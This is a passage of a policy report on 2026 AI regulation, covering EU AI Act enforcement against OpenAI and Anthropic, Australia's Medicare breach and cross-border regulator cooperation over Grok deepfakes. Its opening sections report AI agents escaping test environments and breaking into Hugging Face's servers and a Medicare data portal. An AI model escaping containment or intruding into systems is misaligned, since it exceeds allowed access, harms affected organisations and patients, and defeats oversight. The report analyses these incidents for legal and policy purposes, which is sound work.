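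In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In October Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

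Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and, in October, sent them formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, and Reuters relayed the report. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies. Reports of the plan rely on unnamed sources, and neither company has been found in breach of anything.

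Politics could affect the timing. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a competition law for digital markets. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would risk a similar reaction.

### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exclusion covers agents that escape during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service. He adds that the lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests.

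A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not regulate the testing phase, but that the Act would apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide and has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but not why this particular law applies. A model that breaks into a company's servers affects people in the EU even though nobody offered it to them. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these companies had not meant their tests to leave the simulation.

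The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. That wording would make little sense if a developer's conduct before release never mattered. The Commission could therefore investigate whether each company had adequate risk management for the models it already sells in Europe, and use the breaches as evidence that it did not. Stanciuc's account supports this reading, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

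Article 55 may not cover the incidents, because it applies to models on the EU market and Euronews reports that the incidents happened before the models involved had reached it. If one of those models was already on sale at the time, its developer could not rely on this exclusion. The Next Web describes one of OpenAI's two models as its "flagship", so the release dates are worth checking. If none was on sale, the Commission would have to show that the same faulty safeguards also created risks for the released models.

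Scannell is probably right that the Act does not cover the test itself, but it can still apply to the companies' wider safety systems. An EU court may have to decide where the Act's coverage ends. The Commission could reduce its legal risk by opening a case about risk management, using the escapes as evidence, and keeping as a fallback the claim that an escape puts a model into service.

### Australia's Medicare portal

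Australia learned of a breach much later than Brussels did. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government was preparing tougher measures.

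The delay of about three months is the most serious part of the case. If OpenAI knew in June, it kept the Australian government unaware of an intrusion into government systems. If it did not know, its monitoring missed an agent breaking into a public health service, which is not much more reassuring. Either way, the Australian authorities lost time they could have used to check what the agent had reached, secure the portal and warn people if necessary.

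Australia's data breach rules mainly require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. They work poorly when the intruder is a company's AI agent and the developer may know more about the intrusion than the victim. A duty on developers to notify any organisation their agents enter, within days of finding out, would address this. It would be easier to write than a general AI law, and it would apply even when the effect on patients was small.

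### Did disclosure draw enforcement?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission information before the Commission had any power to demand it, while X and xAI have cooperated in some cases and resisted in others. X answered Ofcom by its deadline and xAI gave Canada detailed replies, but the companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine. X is also challenging its DSA fine in court, and xAI has sued Minnesota and Colorado over their AI laws.

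The Commission opened a formal case over Grok about four weeks after xAI added one-click image editing. More than four months after their disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic had received only requests for information. Their cooperation may have delayed formal action. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Grok was producing millions of images in public, the DSA was already in force, and the research exemption made the AI Act cases legally harder.

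Disclosure almost certainly brought regulators to the two companies sooner. The American response looks similar. In the autumn the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly sent both companies binding demands for documents about safety incidents. It had said nothing publicly about Grok. But staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long. Disclosure matters most when the victim never notices the breach, and Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, initially suspected from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI lab was behind it.

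In those cases, companies have an incentive to hide incidents. Suppose regulators would discover one hidden incident in five and impose the same fine whether or not the company had reported it. Hiding an incident would then cut the expected fine by 80%. To remove that advantage, the fine for a hidden incident would have to be five times as high as for a reported one. A discovered cover-up would also damage the company's reputation, but a company under commercial pressure may not give that risk much weight. Independent experts who advise the Commission have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

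The Act partly corrects this. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office also runs a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which makes hidden incidents more likely to come out. But the definition of a serious incident centres on harms such as death, serious property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that did little damage may not count. If the research exemption covers the tests, the reporting duty may disappear too.

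National authorities setting fines under the Act must also consider whether the company reported the breach itself, whereas the article on fines for general-purpose models mentions a developer's formal commitments but not self-reporting. The Commission can still take self-reporting into account when judging what is proportionate. If it fines OpenAI or Anthropic, it could state how much it reduced the fine for early disclosure and reserve its highest fines for concealment. Other developers could then weigh that reduction against the chance of never being caught.

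## How far the regulators acted together

By December 2026 more than a dozen authorities had taken some action over Grok, but outside the EU no two countries had announced a joint investigation. Much of what officials called coordination consisted of meetings, shared principles and similar timing. Legally binding ways to coordinate existed mostly inside the EU or within single countries.

### From shared statements to joint decisions

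Regulators can issue a shared statement simply by signing it, but they usually need a law that permits them to pass a company's documents to each other. To make a joint decision, they need a law that lets several authorities, or one body on their behalf, decide together. The table lists the main responses to Grok from the loosest cooperation to the closest.

| Degree of coordination | What the authorities do | Examples over Grok |
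|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Publish the same expectations or demands | Statement by 61 privacy authorities; letter from 35 US attorneys general |
| Shared information | Pass on concerns, methods or evidence | Ofcom and Ireland's media regulator took concerns to the European Commission; French authorities gave parts of their file to California and New York |
| Parallel and timed action | Run separate cases, but agree on dates or divide the subject | Ofcom and the ICO on 3 February; Virginia and Oregon on 23 November |
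| Joint investigation or decision | Gather evidence together, or let one body decide for all | Brazil's three agencies; the Commission's DSA case on behalf of 27 countries |

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed on the 11th, Ofcom opened its case on the 12th, California announced an investigation on the 14th, and Canada did so on the 15th. The close dates are not enough to show that the regulators coordinated, because no authority has described a plan and all of them had seen the same news reports in the first days of the year. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026), in *X's Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement*, concluded that enforcement in the same fortnight was fragmented, because some governments blocked the tool while others moved gradually or were still considering what to do.

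### The statement by 61 privacy authorities

On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of more than 130 privacy authorities, coordinated it through its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group. The authorities of Guernsey, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong and Norway chaired the group. In the text, which Jersey's data protection authority reproduces in JOIC's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), they ask organisations that develop or use such systems to:

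- build robust safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the generation of non-consensual intimate imagery, above all where it shows children
- be open about what a system can do, its safeguards, its acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse
- give people an accessible way to ask for the removal of harmful content, and respond quickly
- add stronger protections for children, with clear information for them, their parents and their teachers

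The authorities did not name Grok, but their reference to image generation "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms" leaves little doubt that Grok prompted them to act. They set no deadline and requested no reply. X and xAI could plausibly have claimed to be doing all four things already, and X had announced its main restrictions more than a month earlier. The American attorneys general were much more specific in their January letter. They addressed it to xAI and asked for a setting to block Grok's edits, and anyone can check whether that setting exists.

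*Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (Jahangir, 2026) counts each signatory as a country, but only 41 of the 61 are national authorities. The rest are authorities from provinces, regions, cities and territories, and two EU bodies. Five of the 61 signatories are Canadian.

No authority from the United States, Japan, India, Indonesia or Malaysia signed. Australia's federal privacy regulator and Spain's national one did not sign either, although those of Queensland, Catalonia and the Basque Country did. The national authorities of 13 of the 27 EU countries signed, and Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), signed for the Board as a whole, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. Authorities that did not sign may have lacked the time or the mandate rather than disagreed, and some countries have no independent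 privacy regulator.

The absence of the United States matters most, because xAI's engineers and records are there. The country has no federal data protection authority that could have joined, and the Federal Trade Commission did not sign.

The statement is not binding. Its signatories said only that they "aim to share information on their approaches" where the law allows. The working group's chairs told Jahangir that some laws restrict sharing personal data, for example, but that "the vast majority of compliance activities can be discussed to some level". That is probably true, but discussing a case is much less useful than sharing its documents.

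As an example of cooperation, the chairs cited Hong Kong's public guidance on using chatbots safely, which helped inspire a joint advisory from Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. Such advice puts no pressure on a developer. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, made a better case for the statement. She argued that it shows the authorities are willing to act and agree that these images are a serious privacy problem. She also argued that voluntary cooperation has worked before, even when each authority took its own enforcement action.

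Two of the signatories had already shown that privacy authorities can do much more. In June 2024 the ICO and Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened a joint investigation into a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, and a year later they announced the results together. The ICO fined the company £2.31 million, while the Canadian commissioner, who cannot impose fines, published findings. The ICO had also worked with Australia on Clearview.

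Both authorities then investigated X and xAI over Grok, but separately. Canada finished its investigation in June 2026, and the ICO's was still under way in October. A joint investigation would have let the ICO directly use the detailed written answers Canada obtained. The ICO may have received some of them anyway, but neither authority has said so.

### The Global Online Safety Regulators Network

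Online safety regulators have had their own forum, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, since November 2022. Its members include the regulators of Ireland, the UK, Australia, France, South Korea, Slovakia, South Africa, Fiji and the Netherlands, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Niamh Hodnett appointed Chair of Global Online Safety Regulators Network* (2025). Hodnett, Ireland's Online Safety Commissioner, became its chair for 2026.

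The Network helps regulators learn from each other. In 2025 it set up working groups on supervising companies and on risk assessments, and held a discussion of non-consensual intimate imagery and deepfakes, according to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *GOSRN Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also keeps an index that compares its members' laws. The work on risk assessments is relevant to Grok because both Ofcom and the European Commission are investigating whether X assessed the risks before adding the image tools. If members agreed on what a proper assessment contains, X would find it harder to defend an inadequate one in any of their countries.

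But the Network cannot demand documents, order changes or impose fines. Each member has only the powers that its own country gives it. The Irish regulator's list of members includes neither the European Commission nor any authority from the five countries that blocked Grok or threatened penalties in January. Of the listed members, only Ofcom is known to have opened a formal online safety investigation into Grok's images.

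In January 2026 the Network published a paper on age checks that warned against "regulatory forum shopping", in which companies exploit gaps between jurisdictions, for instance by basing themselves where the rules are weakest. X's conduct over Grok suggests that a company can exploit these gaps more easily by staying where it is and varying its product by country, as X did when it promised to geoblock sexual images only where they were illegal. Regulators could detect this by comparing what Grok produces in each of their countries, a task well suited to the Network.

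When Jahangir asked members in January how they were cooperating, they gave few details. Ofcom said cooperation continued but was affected by national frameworks and limits on information sharing. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said it was engaging closely with other regulators that had seen similar patterns. In an earlier interview, South Korea's regulator had suggested that the Network might one day lead joint investigations if its members had the will and the legal authority.

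That had not happened by December. The Network does not appear to have published a finding, demand or test result about Grok after January, though its members may have exchanged information confidentially. Their public work together was mostly about age checks and age limits. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian eSafety Commissioner, European Union DG CNECT and United Kingdom Ofcom* records that on 3 February, the day Ofcom and the ICO made their announcements about Grok, the European Commission, Ofcom and eSafety took a further step in their cooperation on checking users' ages. In November, Ofcom and eSafety announced a new partnership as Britain prepared to follow Australia in restricting social media accounts for under-16s, according to Ofcom's *UK and Australia join forces to better protect citizens online* (2026).

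Age limits are easier to coordinate than an investigation. Regulators introducing similar rules can compare methods without revealing anything a company told them in confidence, and no company's right to defend itself is at stake. In a live case such as Grok, the law often protects the information that would help another regulator most.

### Where EU coordination has legal force

EU data protection authorities can bind each other through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used the emergency procedure against Meta in July 2023. Its authority temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' online behaviour for targeted advertising without their consent, with a penalty of one million kroner for each day Meta failed to comply. Because the ban was temporary and applied only in Norway, the Norwegian authority asked the EDPB for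 an urgent binding decision. In October the EDPB instructed the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) to impose a ban across the European Economic Area within two weeks, and the DPC did so.

The Board's decision came about 15 weeks after the Norwegian order. No authority has announced a similar step over Grok, although an order in early January could have led to an EU-wide decision by late April on the same timetable. The DPC did not open its inquiry until mid-February. The GDPR also allows joint operations, in which staff from several national authorities investigate together, but the DPC does not appear to have announced one over Grok.

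Britain's ICO and Ireland's DPC opened their Grok cases two weeks apart, and both cover images that Grok posted on X. No shared body can settle a disagreement between them, because Britain gave up its seat on the EDPB when it left the EU. X has to answer each authority separately and could receive conflicting orders.

The DSA has an advisory board, the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit. On 4 February it supported the Commission's investigation of Grok, according to *Evropski odbor za digitalne storitve je podprl preiskavo EK* (2026) by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The Commission had opened the case nine days earlier, so the Board's support gave political backing to a decision already taken. The Board also called for coordinated action on the risks of AI chatbots, according to MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators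 say* (2026). In April the members shared updates on their enforcement work and discussed how to streamline their methods, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026).

The Commission can depart from the Board's advice, as it did in July when it accepted X's plan for correcting its earlier breaches. Its own decisions are binding in all 27 countries. In the Irish Department of Enterprise's *Statement regarding AI-generated explicit images* (2026), published on 15 January, Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister responsible for AI, urged the Commission to act quickly by opening a formal investigation and ordering interim measures to protect people in every member state. The Commission opened the investigation 11 days later but ordered no interim measures.

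### Passing evidence abroad

Regulators must usually keep confidential what companies are required to tell them. To send it abroad, they need a legal gateway, which is a law that permits disclosure to certain kinds of recipients for certain purposes.

Section 114 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) allows Ofcom to share online safety information with overseas regulators that the government has listed in regulations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Online Safety (List of Overseas Regulators) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Act defines an overseas regulator as one whose functions correspond to Ofcom's work on online safety. A privacy authority or a criminal prosecutor does not obviously fit this definition, so Ofcom would probably need another legal ground to send X's answers to Canada's Privacy Commissioner or to the prosecutors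 in Paris.

Australia's information-sharing gateway gives the regulator more discretion. The eSafety Commissioner may disclose information to a foreign online safety authority if satisfied that it will help the authority do its job. That could be useful in the Grok case, because eSafety had already sent legal notices to X about child sexual exploitation and generative AI.

Some bilateral agreements between regulators do not provide for sharing confidential information. Australia and Ireland signed one such agreement around the time that Australia began enforcing its minimum age for social media accounts. The text, published by Coimisiún na Meán (2026), provides for workshops, exchanges of methods and technical tools, and joint public communication. It creates no legal obligations and does not cover confidential information, including information about regulated companies. The two regulators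 can therefore use it to teach each other how to test a chatbot, but eSafety would have to rely on Australian law to pass on X's replies.

Ofcom and the European Commission signed an agreement in May 2024 to support enforcement of the Online Safety Act and the DSA, but its terms are secret. A member of the public asked Ofcom for a copy on 26 January 2026, the day the Commission opened its Grok case. Ofcom refused in February, arguing that publication would damage relations with the Commission and make foreign officials less willing to reach agreements with Ofcom.

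This is a weak justification for withholding the whole text. Ireland and Australia published their agreements, and a general agreement doesn't have to contain evidence from any case. The secrecy also prevents the public and X from knowing whether what X tells Ofcom may reach Brussels, which may lead the company to answer both regulators more cautiously.

The Irish media regulator and Ofcom took their concerns about Grok to the Commission in January, according to an Irish Times report relayed in GCN's *Irish media watchdog engaging with EU over Grok's explicit images*. It is unclear whether they sent documents or only described the problem. The French file sent to California and New York is the clearest known case of evidence on Grok being shared outside the country that gathered it. Europol gave practical help by attending the Paris search, but French authorities kept control of the investigation.

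### Two announcements on 3 February

The British regulators Ofcom and the ICO coordinated better than most regulators in different countries did. On 3 February, Ofcom explained why it could not pursue images that people made privately in the Grok app, and the ICO opened cases that could cover them. Each mentioned the other's announcement. The ICO added that it was working with Ofcom and international regulators to ensure that "our roles are aligned".

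The two regulators ran parallel investigations, as *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes them. They divided the subject but did not merge their evidence or promise a shared decision. Macfarlanes describes them as simultaneously announcing investigations into X and xAI, which overstates what Ofcom did. Ofcom's case was already three weeks old and concerned only X, and it said it was not investigating xAI at that time.

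The division was still useful because, without the ICO's announcement, xAI could have read Ofcom's as a sign that nobody in Britain was examining the app. The arrangement also shows how much regulators can coordinate without new powers, since both used laws they already had.

The ICO and Ofcom set out rules for working together three months later, in the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and Ofcom* (2026). The memorandum is not legally binding, but it explains when each regulator may share information with the other. Ofcom can give the ICO any information it needs for its work, even if another law would normally forbid it. The ICO needs a specific ground, such as a criminal or civil case or the public interest, before it can give Ofcom confidential information. Each must consult the other before using shared material in enforcement or passing it to anyone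 else. They also agreed to coordinate public announcements where practicable.

An unlawful disclosure by Ofcom under the Communications Act is a crime, so staff will ask lawyers first. If two British regulators that meet regularly need such detailed rules, an exchange between London and Jakarta will be slower still. Australia's privacy and online safety regulators signed a similar memorandum in April, according to MLex's *Australian regulators coordinate on privacy, online safety* (2026).

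The two British regulators closed a gap in coverage by coordinating, but this has not visibly saved time, since neither had announced a decision on Grok by early December.

### Joint or separate action

The best argument for acting together is that regulators could share evidence. If they had compared what X and xAI told Brazil, Canada and the Amsterdam court, they would have noticed that the dates the companies gave for the safeguards did not match. Ofcom, the Brazilian agencies and Offlimits also tested Grok separately, at different times and with different methods, so nobody can combine their results to show reliably how Grok changed.

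A common set of demands could also stop a company from offering each country the least it will accept. *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, goes further and argues that the affair shows the need for international AI regulation. It notes that Grok is the only mainstream chatbot marketed as sexually permissive, but that many other generative AI tools also make sexualized images easy to produce. The problem does extend beyond Grok, but an international agreement would take years. Governments already agree on much of what matters here, since sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere.

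Joint action can save work once an investigation is under way, but the claim that it reduces delay is harder to defend, because each partner has to approve the plan and the slowest may hold up the rest. The 61 authorities published their general principles eight weeks after xAI announced the editing feature, whereas Indonesia went from an investigation to a block in three days.

Separate cases also keep one regulator's failure from undermining the others. If the EU's General Court accepts X's argument about who counts as the provider, the Commission's powers over Musk's companies will shrink, but the Canadian findings and the Virginia lawsuit will not be affected. The American refusal to help France did not stop Canada, which had asked the companies directly. In the EU, the Commission decides for all member states under the DSA, so countries that want faster action have to persuade it.

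Another concern is that joint demands would spread the strictest country's rules to others. Indonesia and Malaysia restrict pornography in general, and a developer that wants one product for the whole world may choose to satisfy them. The 61 authorities gave some grounds for this concern by listing "defamatory depictions" and "other harmful content" beside intimate imagery. Countries define defamation very differently, and a vague demand to prevent it could cover political satire.

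A statement that needs 61 signatures is more likely to be too weak than too strict. Strict rules spread more easily through a single court or a large market. For example, xAI could hardly obey the Amsterdam injunction without changing Grok for everyone. A joint demand limited to sexual images of children and nude images of adults made without their consent would carry less risk than many orders that countries issue alone.

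Regulators would therefore gain most by sharing tests and evidence while keeping their decisions separate. Several could test every version of Grok on the same day, using the same prompts and volunteers' photographs, and publish the failure rates for each country. Confidentiality rules mainly protect what companies hand over, so results from testing a public product should be easier to share. The tests would show whether X's geoblocking protected some countries less than others, and regulators could run them without xAI's cooperation.
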